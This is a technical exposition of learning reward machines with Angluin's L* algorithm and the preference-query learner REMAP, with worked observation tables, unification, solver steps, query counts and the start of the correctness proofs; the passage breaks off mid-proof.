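# Learning reward machines with L* when the teacher only compares sequences

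## Reward machines, the L* algorithm and the questions it asks

L* is an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about it. Dana Angluin published it in 1987 in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. Most later work on active automata learning, where a program chooses its own questions instead of working from a fixed set of examples, builds on it. A teacher that knows the hidden target answers the learner's questions, and the learner constructs an automaton from the answers.

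In the original L* algorithm, the learner can ask for the value of any single sequence. In a newer line of work, the learner instead asks the teacher to compare two sequences, and the teacher answers that one ranks higher or that they tie. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri presented REMAP in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) and describe it as the first exact learner of this kind with formal guarantees. They tested it on reward machines, which are small automata that specify the rewards in a reinforcement learning task.

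### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot may learn never to make coffee, or always to make it, regardless of what the user wants.

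The standard example in this literature is OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid with a coffee machine, an office and a few other marked cells. In its Coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and 0 otherwise. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trace one successful walk in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, then goes down twice to the office at (4,4). Without the detour to the coffee machine, the agent makes the same last move, from (4,5) to (4,4), but earns 0. So no function of the position, or even of the last move, can give the correct reward for both walks.

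To describe such a reward, we first use a labelling function to turn the walk into an event sequence. The function outputs the set of propositions that hold at each step ("at the coffee machine", "at the office"), and the event sequence is the string of these sets. The walk above gives {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. Empty steps change nothing in this task, so the examples below omit them and write *c* for reaching the coffee machine and *o* for reaching the office. The walk becomes *co*, and ε is the empty sequence.

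A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and emits a reward on each transition. In the simple form defined by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, it consists of a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states, a function that takes a state and an event to the next state, and a function that takes a state and an event to a number. The machine for the Coffee task needs two ordinary states and one terminal state:

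- In $u_0$ the agent has no coffee. Event *o* leaves the machine in $u_0$ and event *c* moves it to $u_1$, both with reward 0.
- In $u_1$ the agent is carrying coffee. Event *c* leaves the machine in $u_1$ with reward 0, and event *o* moves it to the terminal state $t$ with reward 1.

If an agent tracks the machine's state alongside its own position, its reward is Markovian again, because the reward depends only on these two. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms then apply.

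Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by a finite set of regular expressions, so it cannot represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count of visits to some state. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if episodes have a maximum length, every reward function with finitely many values has a finite automaton that encodes it. However, the construction gives nearly every step of every possible trajectory its own state, which makes it closer to a lookup table than to a useful machine, so in practice what matters is whether a small machine exists.

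### Converting a reward machine to a Moore machine

REMAP learns a slightly different kind of automaton. A Moore machine carries an output on each state, and the output for a sequence is that of the state it ends in. Formally it is a tuple $\langle Q, q_0, \Sigma^I, \Sigma^O, \delta, L\rangle$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $q_0$ the initial state, $\Sigma^I$ the set of possible events, $\Sigma^O$ the set of possible outputs, $\delta$ the transition function and $L$ the function from states to outputs. The machine computes

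$$f(s) = L(\delta(q_0, s))$$

for every event sequence $s$.

A reward machine has its outputs on the transitions, which makes it a Mealy machine. The two types are equivalent, and the conversion is mechanical. For each state of the reward machine, and each reward with which the machine can enter that state, make one Moore state. The output for a sequence is then the reward on its last event. The Coffee task needs no splitting, since every transition into $u_0$ or $u_1$ carries 0 and the only transition into $t$ carries 1. Suppose instead that a delivery sent the machine back to $u_0$, ready for another round. Then $u_0$ would need two copies, one with output 0 and one with output 1. (The initial state has no incoming event at the start, so its output is a matter of convention. Here it is 0.)

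There is one gap to fill. A reward machine has no transitions out of a terminal state, while a complete Moore machine must give an output for every sequence, including *co* followed by more events. Hsiung and colleagues add a single absorbing state, HALT. Every event leads from each terminal state to HALT, and every event from HALT leads back to HALT. In their experiments this completed machine is the teacher's hidden target. Once REMAP has learned a Moore machine, they convert it to a Mealy machine, find the absorbing state and delete it. If HALT has output 0, the Coffee task becomes this machine:

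| State | Situation | Output | After *c* | After *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | no coffee yet | 0 | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | carrying coffee | 0 | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | just delivered | 1 | HALT | HALT |
| HALT | episode over | 0 | HALT | HALT |

So $f(s)=1$ exactly when $s$ consists of any number of *o*'s, then at least one *c*, then a single *o*.

### Why outputs alone can reveal the states

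The learner gets only the outputs for sequences, not the states, and three of the four states above have the same output. It can still recover the states by comparing outputs after further events. Call two prefixes $s$ and $t$ equivalent if $f(s \cdot e) = f(t \cdot e)$ for every continuation $e$, including the empty one. Two prefixes that lead to the same state are equivalent, because the same continuation then gives the same output. The converse holds in the smallest machine for $f$, which has one state for each class of equivalent prefixes. The output of each state is well defined (take $e = ε$), and so are its transitions, because equivalent prefixes remain equivalent after any one further event. Textbooks call this the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

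The prefixes *o* and *coc* both have output 0, and both still have output 0 after any single further event. Appending *co* distinguishes them, since *oco* gives 1 while *cocco* gives 0. This is because *o* leads to $q_0$, where the task is still open, and *coc* leads to HALT.

With $n$ classes, $n-1$ continuations are enough to separate all the states, because each useful continuation splits at least one group of prefixes that earlier ones had not separated. But the learner does not know $n$ or which continuations to try. A fixed set of examples may not contain the useful ones, and Gaon and Brafman recall older results that exact learning from arbitrary labelled examples is computationally hard. Provably efficient learning needs another source of information, which in Angluin's setting is the teacher.

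### How L* works

The learner may ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks for the value of one sequence $s$. In Angluin's original setting, the target is a regular language, a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises, and the answer is yes or no. For a Moore machine, the answer is $f(s)$. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposed machine and the target disagree. The goal is to output a representation of exactly the unknown concept, which Angluin calls exact identification.

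The learner needs both kinds of question to identify the machine efficiently. Any finite set of membership answers fits infinitely many machines, which differ on sequences the learner has not tried. Equivalence queries alone could find the right machine by testing candidates one at a time, but that is far too slow.

L* keeps its answers in an observation table. The rows are a set $S$ of prefixes, together with every extension of a prefix in $S$ by one event, and the columns are a set $E$ of suffixes. The entry in row $s$ and column $e$ is $f(s \cdot e)$. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. Two prefixes with equal rows might lead to the same state, and L* provisionally treats them as if they did. Before it proposes a machine, it makes two checks:

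- The table is *closed* if extending any listed prefix by one event gives a row that a listed prefix already has. Otherwise some transition leads to a state missing from the list, and the learner adds the offending extension to $S$.
- The table is *consistent* if prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after any one further event. Otherwise two prefixes that looked alike cannot share a state. The learner takes the event $\sigma$ and the column $e$ that expose the difference, and adds $\sigma \cdot e$ to $E$.

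After each repair, the learner asks membership queries to fill the new cells. Once the table is closed and consistent, the learner builds a machine from it. The states are the distinct rows of $S$, the initial state is the row of ε, event $\sigma$ leads from the row of $s$ to the row of $s \cdot \sigma$, and the output of a state is its entry in column ε. Closedness guarantees that each transition leads to an existing state, and consistency guarantees that this state is unique. The learner submits the machine as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to $S$ and repeats the process.

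On the Coffee task, the table starts with $S = E = \{ε\}$. The sequences ε, *c* and *o* all have value 0, so the table is closed and consistent, and the learner first proposes a one-state machine that always outputs 0. If the teacher returns the counterexample *co*, $S$ then contains ε, *c* and *co*. The rows of ε and *c* are equal, but *o* has value 0 and *co* has value 1, so the table is inconsistent and the learner adds the suffix *o* to $E$.

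That gives three distinct rows and a three-state machine. The proposal is nearly right, but in it any event after a delivery leads back to the start, so that a second coffee run would earn a second reward. The teacher can object with *cooco*, which has true value 0. With its prefixes in the table, ε and *coo* have equal rows, and one *c* later they do not. The learner adds the suffix *co*, and the table settles:

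| Prefix | ε | *o* | *co* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | $q_0$ |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1 | $q_1$ |
| *co* | 1 | 0 | 0 | $q_2$ |
| *coo* | 0 | 0 | 0 | HALT |

The other nine rows repeat one of these four. The third proposal is correct. The run uses three equivalence queries and the values of 27 different sequences.

L* always terminates with the minimal automaton, and the number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, as the lecture notes *CS 4510* state the result. The argument for the count is brief. Distinct rows always correspond to distinct states of the target, so there are never more than $n$ of them. The machine read off a closed and consistent table is the smallest that agrees with the table, and any other machine of that size that agrees with it is the same machine with its states renamed. A counterexample rules out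 the current proposal, so the next one must have at least one more state. The learner therefore needs at most $n$ equivalence queries. If no counterexample is longer than $m$, the set $S$ never exceeds $n + m(n-1)$ prefixes and $E$ never exceeds $n$ suffixes, which bounds the number of membership queries by

$$\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)\,(1 + |\Sigma^I|)\,n.$$

For the Coffee task, with $n=4$, $m=5$ and two events, the bound is 228. The run used far fewer, partly because the same sequence often appears in several cells.

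### Learners that fill the table with observed rewards

Several groups have applied L* to rewards by writing what the agent observes into its table. Gaon and Brafman, and later Xu and colleagues, use tables of zeros and ones. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to machines whose transitions are random. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses L* to learn a Mealy machine of rewards for an agent that already knows how its environment behaves.

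In Gaon and Brafman's method the environment acts as the teacher, so to answer a membership query the agent has to act out the sequence. This may take many attempts because actions can have random effects. In their implementation the agent gives up after $k$ failures and records a negative answer, so a rewarded sequence that is hard to reproduce can leave a wrong entry in the table. Their proof that the method converges to an optimal policy, however, assumes that the agent tries until it succeeds. For an equivalence query, the agent searches its stored experience for a contradiction and, if it finds none, keeps exploring until one appears.

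### A teacher who can only compare

These learners all need a number for each sequence. If the reward exists only in a person's judgement, somebody has to supply that number. Hsiung and colleagues cite earlier work on human feedback to argue that people are better at comparing than at giving specific values, and they suggest choice overload as the likely reason. This claim motivates their work, but their own teachers are programs, so they have not tested it for event sequences. Comparisons also need not come from individuals. For example, Hsiung and colleagues imagine ranking the ways drivers avoid debris on a road by how often each one occurs in traffic footage.

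In a preference query, the learner asks the teacher which of two sequences ranks higher, and the teacher may answer that they tie. Suppose that the teacher ranks sequences by the output of the state each ends in (people may well use total reward instead), and that the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5. If the teacher answers that *co* ranks higher than *c*, their values could be 1 and 0, 5 and 0, or 5 and 1. If the teacher answers that *c* and *o* tie, their shared value could be 0, 1 or 5. L* needs a value in its table for each of these sequences before it can check anything, and neither answer supplies one.

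## How REMAP runs L* on comparisons, step by step

L* fills its observation table with the value of each sequence, but it needs the actual values only to label each state with an output. The closedness and consistency checks, and the states and transitions that the learner reads off the table, depend only on which entries are equal.

In REMAP, a preference query reveals whether two sequences have the same value, because the teacher can answer that they tie. So the learner writes a variable into each cell where L* would write a number. It uses the ties to find which variables are equal, runs L*'s two checks on the variables, and builds a machine whose outputs are still variables. Then it replaces the variables with numbers that fit all the answers so far and submits the machine as an equivalence query.

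### What REMAP assumes about the teacher

Hsiung and colleagues assume that some Moore machine computes the target, with a finite set $\Sigma^I$ of events and a finite set $\Sigma^O$ of outputs. The teacher and the learner both know these sets. The outputs have a total order, so of any two different outputs, one is higher. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5, the learner knows these numbers and their order from the start, but not which sequences earn which reward.

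The teacher ranks sequences by the output of the state each ends in. Asked about $s_1$ and $s_2$, it answers

$$\text{pref}(s_1, s_2) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(s_1) > f(s_2)\\ 0 & \text{if } f(s_1) = f(s_2)\\ -1 & \text{if } f(s_1) < f(s_2).\end{cases}$$

Such a ranking is a total preorder. The teacher can rank any two sequences, the ranking is transitive, and different sequences may tie.

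This is a strong assumption, because the teacher must compare every pair of sequences the learner picks, even when their lengths are very different, and a tie must mean that the outputs are exactly the same. A person would break it by calling two sequences equal because the difference seemed too small to matter, or by answering the same question differently on another day. The programs that act as teachers in the experiments meet the assumption easily, because they run both sequences through the hidden machine and compare the outputs.

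In return, the learner gets a clear answer to the question it cares about. Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, point out that with this kind of ranking the learner can always determine whether two variables are equal. A single preference query about the two sequences settles it. (If the teacher compared total reward instead, a tie would only show that two sums are equal, and the individual rewards could still differ.)

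Equivalence queries work as in L*, but when the teacher rejects a machine with a counterexample, it also returns the true value of that sequence, so that the learner can correct a number it guessed wrongly.

### The example machine

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate REMAP on a target with two events, *a* and *b*, and two outputs, 0 and 1. The value of a sequence is 1 if it consists of any number of *a*'s, possibly none, followed by a single *b*. Otherwise it is 0. The usual shorthand for this set of sequences is *a\*b*. So *b*, *ab* and *aab* have value 1, while ε, *a*, *ba* and *bb* have value 0. The smallest machine has three states:

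| State | Situation | Output | After *a* | After *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_ε$ | no *b* yet | 0 | $q_ε$ | $q_b$ |
| $q_b$ | first *b* has just happened | 1 | $q_{ba}$ | $q_{ba}$ |
| $q_{ba}$ | something has followed the first *b* | 0 | $q_{ba}$ | $q_{ba}$ |

We can also read the machine as a completed reward machine in which event *b* finishes the task and earns a reward of 1, and *a* is a step on which nothing relevant happens. In this reading, $q_b$ is the terminal state and $q_{ba}$ is HALT. The original reward machine has only two states, $q_ε$ and $q_b$.

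Because only the last output counts, the teacher ranks *bab* equal to ε, even though the agent earned the reward on the first event of *bab*.

### Filling the table with variables

The learner keeps a symbolic observation table, which Hsiung and colleagues write as $\langle S, E, T; \mathcal{C}, \Gamma\rangle$. $S$ and $E$ are the sets of prefixes and suffixes, as in L*. The context $\Gamma$ assigns one variable to each sequence. $T$ puts the variable for $s \cdot e$ into the cell in row $s$ and column $e$. $\mathcal{C}$ is the list of constraints the learner has collected on the variables.

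The context assigns variables to sequences, not to cells, because one sequence can fill several cells. For example, once the table has *b* as both a prefix and a suffix, the sequence *b* appears in row *b* under ε and in row ε under *b*, so both cells must hold the same variable.

REMAP starts with $S = E = \{ε\}$, exactly like L*. The table then has a row for ε and a row for each of its extensions, *a* and *b*. To fill it, the learner performs what Hsiung and colleagues call a symbolic fill:

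1. It creates a fresh variable for every sequence in the table that does not have one yet. Here these are $v_ε$, $v_a$ and $v_b$.
2. It asks preference queries until it knows how all the sequences in the table rank.
3. It unifies the variables, as explained below.

In the second step, Hsiung and colleagues have the learner sort the sequences with randomized quicksort, which usually takes fewer questions than comparing each new sequence with every other one. The learner picks one sequence at random as the pivot, compares each of the others with it, splits them into those that rank lower and those that rank higher, and repeats the procedure within each part. In later fills, it sorts only the new sequences this way, then merges them into the sorted list from earlier fills by repeatedly comparing the sequences at the front of the two lists.

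Sorting establishes whether each pair of neighbours in the list ties or one is higher. By transitivity, these results determine how every other pair compares, so two sequences tie exactly when every pair of neighbours from one to the other ties.

Suppose the learner picks ε as the first pivot. It compares *a* with ε and the teacher answers that they tie. It compares *b* with ε and the teacher answers that *b* ranks higher. Two questions are enough, and the constraints are

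$$\mathcal{C} = \{\, v_a = v_ε,\;\; v_b > v_ε \,\}.$$

If the learner had picked *b* as the pivot, it would have found both other sequences lower and needed a third question to compare those two.

### Unification

At this point the three cells hold three different variables. If the learner ran the closed check now, it would find that row *a* ($v_a$) differs from row ε ($v_ε$). It would add *a* to $S$, create a new variable for *aa*, find that row *aa* differs as well, and continue this way forever. The learner therefore has to put the known equalities into the table before it checks anything.

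Unification means merging variables known to be equal into one class and writing one representative for all of them. REMAP's procedure works through the list of constraints and then the table:

1. For each equality, it looks at which classes the two variables belong to. If neither has a class, they form a new one. If only one does, the other variable joins it. If they belong to different classes, the classes merge. Every class has one representative, chosen by a fixed rule. (In the tables below the representative is the variable that the learner created first.)
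2. It rewrites each inequality in terms of representatives. A variable that has not tied with anything becomes a class of its own.
3. It replaces every variable in the table and in the context with its representative.

The term "unification" comes from Robinson's 1960s work on automated theorem proving, where it means solving equations between compound expressions. In REMAP, each equation relates two plain variables, so unification only requires merging sets of variables.

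In the example, $v_a$ joins the class of $v_ε$, and $v_b$ stays in a class by itself. The table below shows the cells before and after this step, next to the numbers that L* would get from three membership queries.

| Prefix | In $S$ | Fresh variable | After unification | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *a* | no | $v_a$ | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *b* | no | $v_b$ | $v_b$ | 1 |

After unification, REMAP's table has $v_ε$ wherever the L* table has 0 and $v_b$ wherever it has 1. This correspondence holds at every later stage, because two sequences share a representative exactly when they tie, which happens exactly when they have the same output. REMAP's table therefore never holds more distinct variables than there are outputs, which here is two.

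Hsiung and colleagues (2024) describe this unification as greedy. The learner merges the two variables as soon as the teacher reports a tie, and it never has to undo the merge because a tie establishes that they are equal.

### The closed check adds *b*

REMAP checks consistency before closedness. With only one prefix in $S$, there are no two rows to compare, so the table is consistent. It is not closed, because row *b* contains $v_b$ and the only row in $S$ contains $v_ε$. The learner adds *b* to $S$, which brings in the extensions *ba* and *bb*.

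Another symbolic fill creates $v_{ba}$ and $v_{bb}$. The learner compares the two new sequences, which tie, and merges them into the sorted list ε, *a*, *b*. Both tie with ε, so their variables join the class of $v_ε$.

| Prefix | In $S$ | REMAP | L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *b* | yes | $v_b$ | 1 |
| *a* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *ba* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *bb* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |

The table is now closed because every extension has the same row as ε or *b*. It is consistent because the two prefixes in $S$ have different rows. It is also *unified*, Hsiung and colleagues' term for a table whose cells all hold representatives. REMAP requires all three properties before it builds a machine.

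### The first hypothesis and the solver

The learner reads the states and transitions off the rows in the same way as L*. The output of a state is again its entry in column ε, but this entry is now a variable. The result is a *symbolic hypothesis*, a machine with definite states and transitions but unknown outputs. In the example it has two states:

| State | Output | After *a* | After *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
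| row of ε | $v_ε$ | row of ε | row of *b* |
| row of *b* | $v_b$ | row of ε | row of ε |

The teacher can only check a machine with real outputs, so the learner needs a number for each variable. For this it uses an SMT solver, a program that takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the solver in the experiments is Z3.) The learner submits its list $\mathcal{C}$, including any values it has learned from earlier counterexamples. For each variable whose value it does not know, it adds the condition that the value must be one of the possible outputs. At this stage the constraints reduce to

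$$v_ε < v_b, \qquad v_ε = 0 \,\lor\, v_ε = 1, \qquad v_b = 0 \,\lor\, v_b = 1.$$

The only solution is $v_ε = 0$ and $v_b = 1$. The solver returns it as an assignment $\Lambda$ from variables to numbers, and the learner gives the state for row $s$ the output $\Lambda[T(s \cdot ε)]$. The first hypothesis is a two-state machine that outputs 1 after the first *b* and then goes back to the start. L* would build the same machine from its own table.

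The solution is unique here because the table already contains as many classes as there are outputs, but in general it is not. The teacher's answers put the classes in order, so if there are $k$ classes and $p$ possible outputs, and the learner knows no values yet, each solution is a choice of $k$ of the $p$ outputs, which gives $\binom{p}{k}$ solutions.

Suppose the teacher's sequences had the same values as before, but the learner knew only that outputs come from {0, 1, 5}. The two classes could then have the values 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or 1 and 5, and the solver might return any of these. If it returned 0 and 5, the teacher could reject the machine with the counterexample *b* and its true value, 1. Since *b* is already in $S$, the learner would add nothing to the table. It would record $v_b = 1$, which leaves 0 as the only possible value for $v_ε$, and propose the same two states with the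 correct values. If the solver had started with 1 and 5, the learner could have needed two such corrections.

Constraints of this kind don't require a full SMT solver. The classes form a single ordered list, so a short program could assign the outputs in order. A general solver is more useful for more complicated constraints, such as inequalities between sums of rewards.

The solver could also find no solution. If a careless teacher ranked ε below *a* and *a* below *b*, there would be three classes and only two outputs for them. Hsiung and colleagues assume this never happens and leave inconsistent teachers to future work. Sorting also makes inconsistencies harder to notice, because the learner rarely asks a question whose answer it can already infer.

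### The counterexample *bab*

The learner submits the first hypothesis, and the teacher rejects it with the counterexample *bab* and its true value, 0. In the proposed machine, *b* leads from the start to the state with output 1, *a* leads back to the start, and the second *b* leads to output 1 again. The mistake is that the machine treats "no *b* yet" and "something has followed the first *b*" as the same state. (The sequence *bbb* exposes the same mistake and is just as short. Had the teacher returned that instead, the run would have gone through the same steps and ended with the same machine.)

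Like L*, REMAP adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to $S$. ε and *b* are already there, so the new members are *ba* and *bab*. Their new extensions are *baa*, *baba* and *babb*. A symbolic fill then ranks *baa*, *bab*, *baba* and *babb*, the four sequences that have no variable yet. All four tie with ε.

The learner adds the constraint from the teacher's feedback only after this fill. Because $v_{bab}$ has joined the class of $v_ε$, the constraint applies to the whole class, and the learner records $v_ε = 0$. The solver had already found that value in this run, so the feedback adds nothing.

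| Prefix | In $S$ | REMAP | L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *b* | yes | $v_b$ | 1 |
| *ba* | yes | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *bab* | yes | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *a* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *bb* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *baa* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *baba* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |
| *babb* | no | $v_ε$ | 0 |

The table is closed but no longer consistent. The prefixes ε and *ba* have equal rows, but after the event *b* they become *b* and *bab*, whose rows contain $v_b$ and $v_ε$. So ε and *ba* cannot lead to the same state. (The prefixes ε and *bab* conflict in the same way.)

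To repair this, the learner joins the event that exposes the difference, *b*, to the column where the difference appears, ε, and adds the resulting suffix, *b*, to $E$. For each prefix, the new column holds the variable for that prefix followed by *b*.

### The final table

The new column has nine cells. Four, in rows ε, *b*, *ba* and *bab*, correspond to the sequences *b*, *bb*, *bab* and *babb*, which already have variables. The other five correspond to *ab*, *bbb*, *baab*, *babab* and *babbb*. The learner sorts these five sequences, merges them into its list and unifies. It finds that *ab* ties with *b* and the other four tie with ε.

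| Prefix | In $S$ | REMAP, column ε | REMAP, column *b* | L*, column ε | L*, column *b* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | $v_ε$ | $v_b$ | 0 | 1 | $q_ε$ |
| *b* | yes | $v_b$ | $v_ε$ | 1 | 0 | $q_b$ |
| *ba* | yes | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |
| *bab* | yes | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |
| *a* | no | $v_ε$ | $v_b$ | 0 | 1 | $q_ε$ |
| *bb* | no | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |
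| *baa* | no | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |
| *baba* | no | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |
| *babb* | no | $v_ε$ | $v_ε$ | 0 | 0 | $q_{ba}$ |

The prefixes in $S$ now have three distinct rows. Every extension has one of these rows, so the table is closed. The only two prefixes in $S$ with equal rows are *ba* and *bab*, and their extensions all have that same row, so the table is consistent.

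The transitions follow from the rows. From ε, event *a* leads back to ε, because rows *a* and ε are equal, and event *b* leads to *b*. From *b*, both events lead to *ba*, and from *ba*, both events lead back to *ba*. The solver again assigns 0 to $v_ε$ and 1 to $v_b$. The learner submits this three-state machine, which is the target, and the teacher accepts it.

### Counting the questions

The final table has nine rows and two columns, or 18 cells. Four sequences (*b*, *bb*, *bab* and *babb*) appear in two cells each, so there are 14 different sequences, and L* asks one membership query for each. REMAP and L* each use two equivalence queries.

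The number of comparisons depends on how the learner ranks the sequences. If it compares every pair of the 14 sequences, it makes $\binom{14}{2} = 14 \cdot 13 / 2 = 91$ preference queries. Each fill that adds $N$ new sequences to $O$ old ones contributes $\binom{N}{2}$ comparisons among the new sequences and $N \cdot O$ between new and old. If the learner instead uses quicksort and merging, it needs at most $\binom{N}{2}$ comparisons to sort the new sequences, because quicksort never compares a pair twice, and at most $N + O - 1$ to merge them into the old list.

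| Fill | New sequences | Membership queries (L*) | Comparing all pairs | Quicksort and merge, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ε, *a*, *b* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *b* added to $S$ | *ba*, *bb* | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| counterexample *bab* | *baa*, *bab*, *baba*, *babb* | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| *b* added to $E$ | *ab*, *bbb*, *baab*, *babab*, *babbb* | 5 | 55 | 23 |
| total | 14 | 14 | 91 | 45 |

Sorting at least halves the number of comparisons in this run, even with the unluckiest choice of pivots.

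But 45 comparisons are still far more than the problem requires. Since there are only two outputs and ε has the lower one, the learner could just compare each of the other 13 sequences with ε. A tie would put the sequence in the class of $v_ε$, and a higher rank would put it in the class of $v_b$. This takes 13 comparisons, one fewer than the number of membership queries L* makes. With more outputs, once the table contains all $k$ of them, the learner can place a new sequence by binary search among the $k$ representatives. This takes at most $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor$ comparisons because each answer may also be a tie. A linear merge may instead go through the whole list of old sequences at every fill.

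This difference grows with the table. The lecture slides *Learning with queries* show an L* run on a four-state machine with two events. The last table has 13 rows and 3 columns and covers 27 different sequences. The final suffix adds seven sequences to the existing twenty, so L* asks seven membership queries. Comparing every pair that includes a new sequence would take 161 preference queries, quicksort and merging would take at most 47, and comparing each new sequence with one representative would take 7.

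When there are few possible outputs, a learner that uses representatives needs roughly as many comparisons as L* needs values. Comparisons then save a person effort only if each one is easier than naming a value. The published version of REMAP instead sorts its sequences, and in Hsiung and colleagues' measurements the number of comparisons grows somewhat faster than the number of sequences.

Many of these comparisons would also be strange to ask a person to make. When *a\*b* is read as a reward machine, the episode ends with the first *b*, so only four of the 14 sequences in the final table (ε, *a*, *b* and *ab*) can happen. The other ten continue past the end of the episode, and the learner needs the teacher to confirm that they tie with ε. A program that holds the completed machine can do this easily, but a person would have to rank sequences that never occur, such as *baba* and *babb*,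 by a convention about what HALT is worth. A learner that could detect the end of an episode could assign such sequences to HALT without asking.

### Which steps of L* changed

REMAP keeps the loop of L* and changes what happens inside some of the steps:

| Step | L* | REMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $S = E = \{ε\}$ | same |
| Fill a cell | membership query gives a number | fresh variable, then preference queries |
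| Prepare the table for the checks | nothing to do | unification |
| Consistency check and its repair | add $\sigma \cdot e$ to $E$ | same, on representatives |
| Closed check and its repair | add the new row's prefix to $S$ | same, on representatives |
| Read off states and transitions | distinct rows and matching rows | same |
| Label the states | copy the entry in column ε | solver assigns a number to each representative |
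| Equivalence query | counterexample | counterexample and its true value |
| Process the counterexample | add it and its prefixes to $S$ | same, then record the value |

The timing also differs slightly. In the full listing of REMAP, the learner can repair one inconsistency and one failure of closedness in the same pass before it fills the new cells, so it has to merge lists less often.

REMAP keeps the steps of L* that only check whether table entries are equal. Unification makes equality between variables match equality between values, so Angluin's arguments about the table carry over with few changes. The steps that deal with numbers change more, so the learner can conclude less from a rejection. A machine rejected in L* has too few states, but one rejected in REMAP may have the correct states and only the wrong numbers, as in the example with outputs 0, 1 and 5. The learner may therefore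 need additional equivalence queries to find the right numbers, and the maximum number of these queries depends on how many outputs there are.

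## Proofs of correctness, minimality and query count

REMAP stops only when the teacher accepts a machine, so any machine it returns is correct if the equivalence check is exact. Hsiung and colleagues prove in five theorems that REMAP always terminates, that no smaller machine is correct, and that the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the target. They do this mostly by adapting Angluin's lemmas to a table of variables. The proofs assume the teacher described in the previous section, which answers every comparison consistently and gives the true value with every counterexample.

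### Why the checks survive the change of table

L*'s closedness and consistency checks depend only on which table entries are equal, and the teacher reveals this by reporting ties. So for the same prefixes and suffixes, REMAP's table should pass each check exactly when L*'s table does.

Hsiung and colleagues do not state this as a separate result, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines. Take any set $S$ of prefixes and any set $E$ of suffixes. Fill one table with true values, as in L*, and another with representatives, as in REMAP. For any two sequences $x$ and $y$ that occur in the tables,

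$$x \text{ and } y \text{ share a representative} \iff \text{pref}(x,y)=0 \iff f(x)=f(y).$$

The right-hand equivalence is the definition of the teacher's answer. The left-hand one holds because the learner merges variables only after a tie and finds every tie, since sorting determines how each pair compares.

Two prefixes therefore have equal rows in one table exactly when they have equal rows in the other. Whether a table is closed and consistent depends only on which rows are equal, so both tables pass a given check or both fail it. When they fail, the same extension has a new row in both tables, or the same event and column separate two prefixes with equal rows, so both learners can make the same repair.

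If the teacher reported a false tie, two prefixes that lead to different states could have equal rows. If the learner missed a tie, two prefixes that lead to the same state could have different rows, and the closedness check could keep finding new rows that don't correspond to new states. The same would happen if the check were run on fresh variables before unification.

The equivalence holds for a given $S$ and $E$, but the two algorithms can still produce different tables. REMAP may receive a counterexample only because the solver chose a wrong value. L* would never receive that counterexample, and adding the counterexample's prefixes makes REMAP's table larger than necessary. The extra rows don't affect the argument, because the equivalence also holds for the larger sets.

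### One structure, several sets of outputs

In REMAP, a closed and consistent table gives a family of machines, one for each way the solver can assign numbers, whereas in L* it gives a single machine. Hsiung and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every machine in this family fits all the constraints collected so far, and that any other machine that fits them has more states.

The machines in the family have the same states and transitions, because the learner determines both from the rows before it calls the solver. Only the outputs depend on the solution. In the earlier example with possible outputs 0, 1 and 5, the family contains three machines.

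To see that each member fits the constraints, it is enough to show that the machine reproduces its own table, so that after reading $s \cdot e$ it is in a state labelled with the variable in row $s$ and column $e$. An induction on the length of the suffix proves this:

- After any prefix $s$ in the table, the machine is in the state for row $s$. This follows event by event from the way the learner defines the transitions. The label of that state is the entry in column ε, so the claim holds for $e = ε$.
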